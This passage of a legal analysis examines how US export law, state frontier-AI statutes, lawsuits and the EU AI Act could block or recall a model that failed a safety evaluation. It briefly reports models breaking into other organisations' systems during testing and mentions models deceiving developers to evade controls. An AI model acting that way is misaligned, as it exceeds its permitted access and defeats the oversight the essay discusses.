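Export controls do not forbid a company to serve Americans, so a developer could comply by checking identity documents and admitting only citizens, permanent residents and a few other protected groups. It would lose its customers abroad, and its own foreign researchers would need licences to work on the model. Rozenshtein points out that some of those researchers might be the people who could repair the safeguards. Anthropic had no time to set up a domestic service, but a developer that prepared in advance could probably keep one running.

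**Published weights.** Weights are the part of a model that best fits the definition of technology, so a private transfer of them to a foreign company is the easiest case for Commerce. But the regulations do not apply to technology or software that its owner has made public without restricting its further distribution. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download could therefore argue that export controls no longer apply to them. This would perversely give the one release that nobody can undo more protection than a hosted service that the developer can switch off. Commerce could try to close the gap with a new rule, as it did in 2020 for files for 3D-printing guns, but it would have to act before the weights were published.

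The government might be better served by another part of the export rules, which lets Commerce require a licence for "support" that Americans give to certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services. Support can include services as well as shipments, so Commerce could avoid the argument about whether access is an export. But it would have to connect the service to one of those programmes or intelligence services, and it would struggle to do so for hundreds of millions of ordinary customers.

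The **International Emergency Economic Powers Act** lets the president, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, block many kinds of dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia, so it fits remote access better than export law does. The Act exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges in Washington, D.C., and Pennsylvania relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and a developer would argue that it also covers a chatbot's answers. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices will not read it as broadly as presidents would like.

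The **Defense Production Act** at least applies inside the United States, and part of it lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A lawyer might argue that this includes taking computing power away from a dangerous model. But Congress wrote the Act to get things made, and a court would probably be sceptical of using it to keep a finished product off the market.

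### Free speech and a ban on access

In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on expression before it happens. The opinion is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and never issued another.

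Other appeals courts have been more cautious. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the judges agreed that source code is protected speech but said courts should also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, because nobody communicates ideas to another person through trillions of numbers. They expect courts to protect text that people create with a model as those people's speech. The First Amendment also protects the right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office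 in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American who lost access to Fable could argue that the government had taken away a means of both writing and reading.

The government's best argument is that the order was meant to prevent hacking and did not target the content of anyone's speech. Courts usually apply a less demanding test to rules that don't target content. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned, and gave considerable weight to the government's fears about data collection. But Congress had debated and passed that law, while the order against Anthropic was a private letter from one official. If a court saw the order as a licensing scheme for speech, it would conflict with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to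 decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof there. Lutnick's letter included none of those protections.

Mark and Scher think a well-designed approval system could survive a First Amendment challenge, and that seems right. The June order was harder to defend because it covered every use of the models, from security research to school essays. Even so, a judge with doubts about the order would probably prefer to rule on the narrower ground that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority.

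### The only known lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, has Canadian developers working from Canada who could no longer use Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, and it planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued among other things that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act.

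Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to stop, so the judge may never decide whether the order was lawful. Legion could reply that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement, and that a government should not be able to avoid review by withdrawing each order before a judge rules on it. Judges sometimes accept that argument if the same plaintiff is likely to be harmed again.

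In August 2026, in a separate dispute that did not concern export controls, Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her remark that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". Lin found that officials had illegally punished the company for its criticism, and she called the record behind their actions "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ruling would still help a developer who claimed that an export order was retaliation, because it shows that a judge may look closely at the evidence even when the government cites national security. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, but a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth,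 who had celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon was right to drop Anthropic.

The lack of a ruling helps the government for now. S&P Global reports that a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now understand that BIS can restrict a model if they bypass the voluntary process in the June executive order. A developer that doubts the legal basis for a restriction would have to sue while its product was off the market, or keep offering the product and risk prosecution. Anthropic chose to negotiate, although it had better reasons than most to fight.

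### If the letter came to Dunmore

Commerce could send Dunmore AI a similar letter about Dunmore 4, and Pell's finding would support that letter better than Amazon's finding supported the order against Anthropic. The export regulations have a separate provision for items that may help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It applies worldwide, so Commerce would not need to connect a customer in Portugal to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. It would still need to show that using a hosted model is an export.

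Pell has no right to demand such an order. Dunmore's cloud provider might be able to test the model itself and call an official, as Amazon did. Before launch day, Dunmore should find out whether it can separate American users from foreign ones, and should have a licence application and a court filing ready. With these preparations, if a letter arrived late on a Friday, Dunmore might lose its foreign customers for a while, but would not necessarily have to stop the whole launch.

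## Using US state law and the ordinary courts

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier models, but none lets an official or a judge block a release because a model failed an evaluation. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 phases in from the same date. Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a release that violates that framework can also violate state law. To stop such a release, an attorney general would have to seek a court order under older laws against unfair business practices. No attorney general is known to have tried this with a frontier model.

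### What the three statutes require

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

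| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026; registration from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Must the developer publish an adverse finding? | In summary, by release day, if it comes from an assessment under the framework | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted annual audit report |
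| Must it report the finding to the state? | Only summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California, plus the redacted audit report |
| Must it act on the finding? | Only if its framework requires it | Only if its framework requires it | Only if its framework requires it |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
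| Who enforces this? | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Does the statute provide for an order against release? | No | No | No |

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved, before or on the day of release. The public may therefore learn of a failure only when the model is already on sale. A developer might also argue that it need not mention a particular test because it commissioned that test outside its framework. That would be risky, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

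A failed safety evaluation usually won't trigger the emergency reporting rules. They cover "critical safety incidents", most of which require actual harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but it excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke it. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which leaves outside evaluators less protected than a developer's own safety staff.

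The duty to comply with the framework is the most useful part of these laws for someone with an adverse finding. If a developer commits in its framework not to launch any model until its safeguards pass, launching one that failed is a violation. But a $1 million penalty is trivial for a company selling a frontier model. The developer can also amend its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore drop a condition and launch the model before publishing the change, although leaving the old framework on its website in the meantime might itself be misleading.

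Illinois also requires an annual outside audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company follows the statute and its own framework, not whether each model is safe. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. An audit could give the attorney general good evidence of a violation, but quite possibly months after the model's launch.

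New York and Illinois forbid large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so a developer could comply even if its model had failed every safety test. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

New York's new frontier AI office, part of the state's financial regulator, can also add reporting requirements. It could perhaps require developers to send it adverse findings before launch, but the Act gives it no power to forbid the launch.

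### The bans that California and New York gave up

California nearly enacted a release ban. Section 22603(c) of *SB 1047* would have prohibited making a covered model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The attorney general could have asked for an injunction, damages and, for the most serious violations, a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous their uses were. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats as the milder successor.

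New York's legislature passed a similar ban. Section 1421(2) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Another section let the attorney general seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation.

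Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on California's. The replacement contains neither the ban nor the injunction clause. Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

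The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after becoming law. On a literal reading, New York therefore had an enforceable ban on unreasonably dangerous releases for eight days, until the amendment moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. No enforcement action from that period is known.

Under either ban, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable, so an adverse finding would not have stopped a release automatically. SB 1047 listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the rigour of its testing and how its safety protocol compared with those of its rivals. Developers could fairly complain that they would not know in advance what a judge would find unreasonable, although juries already apply much the same standard after an accident and the bans would have let a court apply it earlier.

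### How an attorney general could still seek an injunction

All three current statutes leave remedies under other laws intact, and each state has a broad law against dishonest business practices. In New York, the attorney general can seek an injunction against repeated fraud or illegality in business, and conduct that affects more than one person counts as repeated. In Illinois, the attorney general can sue a company that is "about to" use a deceptive practice, and so doesn't have to wait for the launch.

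If a developer falsely advertised that independent experts had confirmed its safeguards, the state would have a strong deception case. But, as with the FTC's similar power, the case might not stop the release. The developer could obey an order to correct the claim by publishing the bad result, then launch the model anyway.

An attorney general would do better to rely on a breach of the framework. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court forbid any "unlawful" business practice, including one that violates another statute. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so if the framework forbids a release, releasing the model violates SB 53 and a court order against that violation would block the release.

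The developer would reply that the legislature chose a capped penalty for this violation and deliberately left out injunctions. That argument has some support. SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. Illinois legislators also know how to provide for injunctions when they want them. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Privacy Act*, expressly provides for injunctions and for every remedy in the state's consumer fraud law, whereas SB 315 provides for neither.

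The attorney general probably has the better argument in California. SB 53 requires its own procedure only for the civil penalty, and it expressly does not limit remedies under existing law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed customers to sue under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under that statute directly. A court might treat SB 53 differently, but the lack of an injunction clause doesn't seem to rule out an injunction.

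A public authority also has some advantages over an evaluator suing on a contract. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's Supreme Court held that if a government body will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, courts should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. The state also does not have to post security.

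California courts have used these powers against large technology companies. In August 2020, at the request of the attorney general and three city attorneys, a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors. An appeals court upheld the order in October. But the legislature had expressly authorised injunctions for that violation. The companies also appealed quickly, as a frontier developer would, and the order was on hold during the appeal. Voters then changed the law in November, so the order never changed how the companies operated.

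The hardest part would be proving the breach. Developers' frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, tend to make release depend on the company's own judgement that the risk is acceptable. An attorney general can't easily show that a company broke a promise to use its judgement, unless the company skipped the process altogether or plainly didn't believe its own conclusion.

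### Why a private plaintiff would probably fail

A member of the public who wants to stop a release has to identify a legal right that the developer is about to violate. Negligence law does not provide one, because a negligence claim requires an injury. Private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. A customer who paid for a subscription because of a false safety claim could meet that requirement, but the court would again be more likely to order the developer to correct the claim than to block the release.

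The plaintiff must also show that the harm is imminent and would affect them personally. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court explained that federal courts require a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", or at least a substantial risk. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that might destroy the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 an appeals court held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury.

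A failed safety evaluation is much better evidence than those plaintiffs had. But for the model to hurt a particular person, some unknown criminal would have to get access to it, obtain help from it that they could not find elsewhere, and carry out an attack that harmed that person. Each step may be plausible, but few judges would call the resulting harm imminent.

State courts are sometimes more willing to act early. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous waste site and remove the waste, although the state's environmental agency had issued permits for it. Experts had testified that chemicals there could mix and cause explosions or fires. The court said it did not have to wait for a highly probable disaster to happen before acting. In a separate opinion, one judge added that a lower probability should be enough if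 the possible harm is severe. That is the best argument available to someone trying to stop a dangerous model, but it was not part of the court's opinion. The people of Wilsonville also lived next to the site. A claim that a model threatens everyone is harder to bring, because a private person who sues over a public nuisance normally has to show a special injury that the rest of the public does not share.

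### The failed assessment as evidence in a later lawsuit

A failed safety evaluation is much more useful in court after someone has been hurt. A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury as a result. A failed evaluation from before the release helps show that the developer could foresee the danger and had a chance to prevent it.

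*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) shows how expensive this can be. A Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and severely burning a 13-year-old passenger. The jury heard that Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel system and that cheap fixes were available. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. The trial judge reduced them to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount.

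California allows punitive damages against a company that consciously disregards other people's safety, but only if a director, officer or senior manager was personally involved or approved the conduct. A company is therefore more exposed to these damages if an evaluator's warning reached its chief executive or board. California courts can also presume negligence if a defendant violated a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that broke its framework might face that presumption.

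The plaintiff would still face problems with evidence and causation. A judge will normally admit an evaluator's report to show that the developer received a warning, but proving that the model was unsafe may require the evaluator to testify. The developer will blame the criminal who misused its model and argue that the criminal could have found the same information elsewhere, so the model made no difference.

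This kind of liability deters a developer only if it expects someone to trace the harm to its model and expects to be able to pay the damages. A catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth, leaving victims to bear the rest. The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to avoid creating evidence that could be used against them. They might commission fewer tests, or have their lawyers hire the evaluator in the hope of keeping the report confidential. But a developer that released a powerful model without serious testing would look careless to a jury for that reason alone. Liability probably makes developers fix problems that are cheap to fix, but it seems much less reliable when the fix means giving up a launch worth billions.

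### Dunmore 4 before a Californian judge

Suppose Dunmore AI is headquartered in California, is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and plans to launch in late December 2026. Pell's contract still prevents it from volunteering its finding to the attorney general, and the Act's whistleblower protections don't cover Pell's staff because they are contractors.

Dunmore's own risk staff are in a better position. The company can't use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that SB 53 has been violated. One of them sends Pell's report to the attorney general, who can then subpoena the rest of the file, including Pell's unanswered requests for the complete system.

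Dunmore's draft transparency report says that "independent experts tested the model's safeguards" but leaves out the result. A warning from the attorney general would probably get that sentence corrected. The dispute over the release is harder to resolve because Dunmore's framework lets the CEO decide whether a model passes. Dunmore says the CEO considered Pell's report and reasonably concluded that the filters solve the problem. The attorney general says the CEO had no test of the filters to rely on.

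A judge might well refuse to ban the launch on this evidence, but might agree to a more modest order that delays it briefly while Pell tests the complete system. Dunmore claims that the complete system is safe, so it would struggle to explain why a test would do Dunmore serious harm. Dunmore could try to avoid the order by amending its framework first, but it would have to publish its reasons.

Suppose nobody sues and Dunmore launches on time. Eight months later, a man with no scientific training uses the model to produce a toxin, and several people die. Their families' lawyers would start with Pell's report, dated fourteen days before the launch, and the list of directors who received it. Dunmore would argue that the man could have learned everything from a library, so Pell's notes on the mistakes the model corrected would become the most important evidence in the case.

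### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the three state laws. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) points out that only Congress can displace state law by statute. Congress has declined to do so more than once. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a measure against state AI laws from the budget bill. That December, Republicans gave up on adding one to the annual defence bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

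Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. The attorney general followed in January with a memo on the task force (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). But the task force can't suspend a state law without suing and persuading a judge, which Baker Botts expects to take considerable time (*Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*).

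In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that Colorado's was the only state law the order had singled out. The law dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophic risk. Colorado replaced it in May before any court had ruled, so the case set no precedent for or against laws like SB 53.

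In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority. The statement was still a proposal on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

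SB 53 could also face a First Amendment challenge. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* predicts that the Justice Department will argue that such laws force companies to speak, though it calls the administration's legal theories "fragile or untested in application". A developer would cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. The state could answer that safety test results are facts about a product, like a crash test rating, whereas what counts as hate speech is a matter of opinion. That answer seems fairly strong for test results but weaker for the parts of a framework that explain a company's views on risk.

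Congress may yet decide whether federal law overrides state AI laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that industry wants one national standard, while the privacy centre's director wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that a leading Democratic sponsor is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in five more states in November. Those officials have no frontier safety statute to enforce yet, but they can already use their states' general laws against deceptive business practices.

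## Using the EU AI Act to restrict or withdraw a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model because of the danger it poses, and can fine a developer that refuses. It gained these powers under the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026. No American official has a comparable power created specifically for this purpose. But the procedure can easily take longer than the time left before a launch, and an outside evaluator has no right to start it. By early December, the most severe step the Commission had taken was to send written questions.

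### Which models the rules cover

The Act's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* describes this as a risk specific to models with high-impact capabilities. The risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights.

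In practice, whether a model qualifies depends mostly on the computing power used to train it. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) explains that a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

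The developer, whom the Act calls the provider, must test the model with up-to-date methods, including attacks on its safeguards, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers who publish their models' weights have the same duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

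Article 55 sets no pass mark, so a model that fails a safety test doesn't automatically have to stay off the market. The provider has to reduce the risk, and the Commission has to judge whether the provider has done enough.

### From the first question to a recall

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, prefers to start with informal technical discussions with providers. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions the Office's "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use formal powers if they are not sufficient. Four articles set out the formal powers, and each has its own trigger.

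- **An alert.** Under *Article 90*, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, and SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) shows that at least a simple majority of them must agree. The alert has to give facts and reasons, but it doesn't oblige the AI Office to do anything.
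- **Questions.** *Article 91* lets the Commission demand a provider's safety documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The panel can also ask it to send a request, with reasons.
- **An evaluation.** Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model if the provider's answers are not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risk at EU level, "in particular" after an alert. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. An alert helps, but the AI Office can act without one.
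- **Measures.** *Article 93* lets the Commission request action "where necessary and appropriate". It can request extra safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it asks for information, access or measures. If, during a dialogue about measures, the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

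Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern to require extra safeguards, but oddly, it can order a recall, which is much harsher, whenever that is necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article lets the Commission pull a model from the market without testing it. A provider would object that EU law requires public bodies to choose the least burdensome measure that works. A court would probably agree that a recall needs at least as much evidence as extra safeguards do, so the Commission would be wise to complete an evaluation first.

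If the European Commission evaluates a model, its testers could see far more than most outside evaluators do. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the testers do.

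The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the test, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with this or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This sensible rule could exclude some of the most experienced people, because many of them have recently worked for a developer. An evaluator that has just reported a failure to its client may therefore be a poor candidate to repeat the test for the Commission.

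### Why a "request" has force

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures, which sounds as if a provider could decline. The articles on information and access also use the word "request", but each adds that the provider "shall" supply what the Commission asks for, and Article 93 has no such sentence.

Under Article 101, the Commission can enforce a measure requested under Article 93 by fining a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for ignoring a recall. It could face fines on the same scale for refusing information or access, or for breaching the Act's safety duties.

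A rich developer might consider paying a fine instead of obeying an order to restrict or withdraw its model. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a fine that grows with each day of disobedience, but it doesn't give the Commission power to impose one on model providers. The Commission also can't physically block a model by shutting down servers in the United States. It can collect a fine through national courts in the EU, and it would treat continued sales as a longer and more serious breach when setting the amount. European banks and hospitals would also be reluctant to keep using a model that the Commission had told its maker to withdraw. These pressures are probably enough to make most companies comply.

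The provider of a hosted model can comply with a recall by cutting off European users, but no recall can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

### Stopping a model before launch

An evaluator usually wants action before a model's release. Article 93 lets the Commission restrict a model's availability on the market, which seems broad enough to cover a model that is about to go on sale. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* cites two provisions that exclude from the Act models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

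This exemption is already in dispute because OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during testing over the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers consider such testing beyond the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this second view some support, because Article 55 covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*) and providers have to notify the Commission while they are still developing one.

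The exemption seems less of a problem for a model two weeks from launch, because an order not to sell it would leave the developer free to continue its research. The developer could still argue that it can't have broken rules for models on the market before releasing its own.

The implementing regulation of July 2026 offers a faster route. Article 5(3) allows the Commission to order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To do so, the Commission must find an infringement prima facie, meaning on a first look at the evidence, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission doesn't need an alert, a dialogue or an evaluation of its own. This power is the nearest European equivalent to the emergency orders that some members of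 the US Congress have proposed.

The power is legally vulnerable because it appears in the implementing regulation and not in the Act's own rules on models. The EU's treaties let the Commission use such regulations to carry out a law, but not to give itself important new powers. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's two big laws on online platforms, both provide for interim measures in the statute itself. The AI Act provides for implementing rules only on the detailed arrangements for evaluations and on the arrangements and safeguards in proceedings that may lead to fines, and a ban on a launch seems to go beyond these.

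The Commission's best answer to this objection is *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). The Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the legislation didn't mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to matter. The Commission could add that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. The objection is serious, but a judge who thought the model was dangerous would probably try hard to find grounds for rejecting it.

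Article 101 also lists no specific fine for disobeying an interim order. The Commission could avoid that gap by requesting the same restriction under Article 93 at the same time.

### What the Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

Article 55 of the AI Act requires testing without specifying who must do it. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, as saying that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them.

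The requirement for outsiders comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's chairs call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Most of the relevant providers have signed it. Under Article 55(2), a company that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

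According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The access they provide should be adequate, and the code's examples include the model's chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that this depends partly on comparable performance on benchmarks.
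- The developer has made reasonable efforts but can't find a qualified evaluator.

If developers interpret the first exception broadly, it could exempt many new models from the rule, because most new models resemble their predecessors. Benchmarks also measure a model's abilities better than they measure whether its safeguards work.

An adverse finding has no automatic effect under the code. Signatories promise to release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, but each signatory decides this itself, as it does under its own safety framework.

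A signatory to the code has to give the AI Office a report on each new model around the time of its release, so the office may not learn of a failed evaluation until launch day. The signatory must include the outside evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality allows. If an evaluator found a serious failure and the developer dismissed it without a good reason, the Commission could still use that as evidence that the developer had not mitigated the risk.

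An evaluator that doesn't want to wait has few formal routes. The AI Office's ordinary complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider, so a worried customer has a clearer route than the evaluator. The best option for an evaluator's staff is the whistleblower tool, which is open to contractors and lets people who report stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions.

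The EU's whistleblower directive has also covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. It protects people who work for a company's contractors if they have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and concerns a breach. A confidentiality clause can't waive that protection.

### Where a certifier's refusal does block a product

The Act also lets some private evaluators block the sale of certain "high-risk" AI systems, but not the release of models. High-risk systems include software for medical diagnosis and for identifying people by their faces. Some need a certificate from a notified body, a private certification company approved by a member state. If the body finds that a system doesn't meet the requirements, it must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. Without the certificate, the developer can't lawfully sell the system in the EU.

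A company that is refused a certificate can fix the product, appeal, or try another certifier (a "notified body" under the Act). The last option is harder because the Act requires notified bodies to tell each other about refusals. Many high-risk systems don't need an outside certificate, because the Act lets their makers assess the systems themselves.

A general-purpose model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful. If a hospital supplier built a diagnostic tool on a frontier model, a notified body could refuse to certify the tool, but the model could stay on sale to everyone else. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the rules for high-risk systems will now apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products only from 2 August 2028.

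Those dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. It did not weaken the Commission's powers over models. The Commission's copy of Article 93, which marks changes made by the Omnibus, shows none, and the duties in *Article 55* are the same as when the EU adopted the Act. In May, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* concluded that the proposed delay would not directly affect these powers.

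### Hearings and appeals

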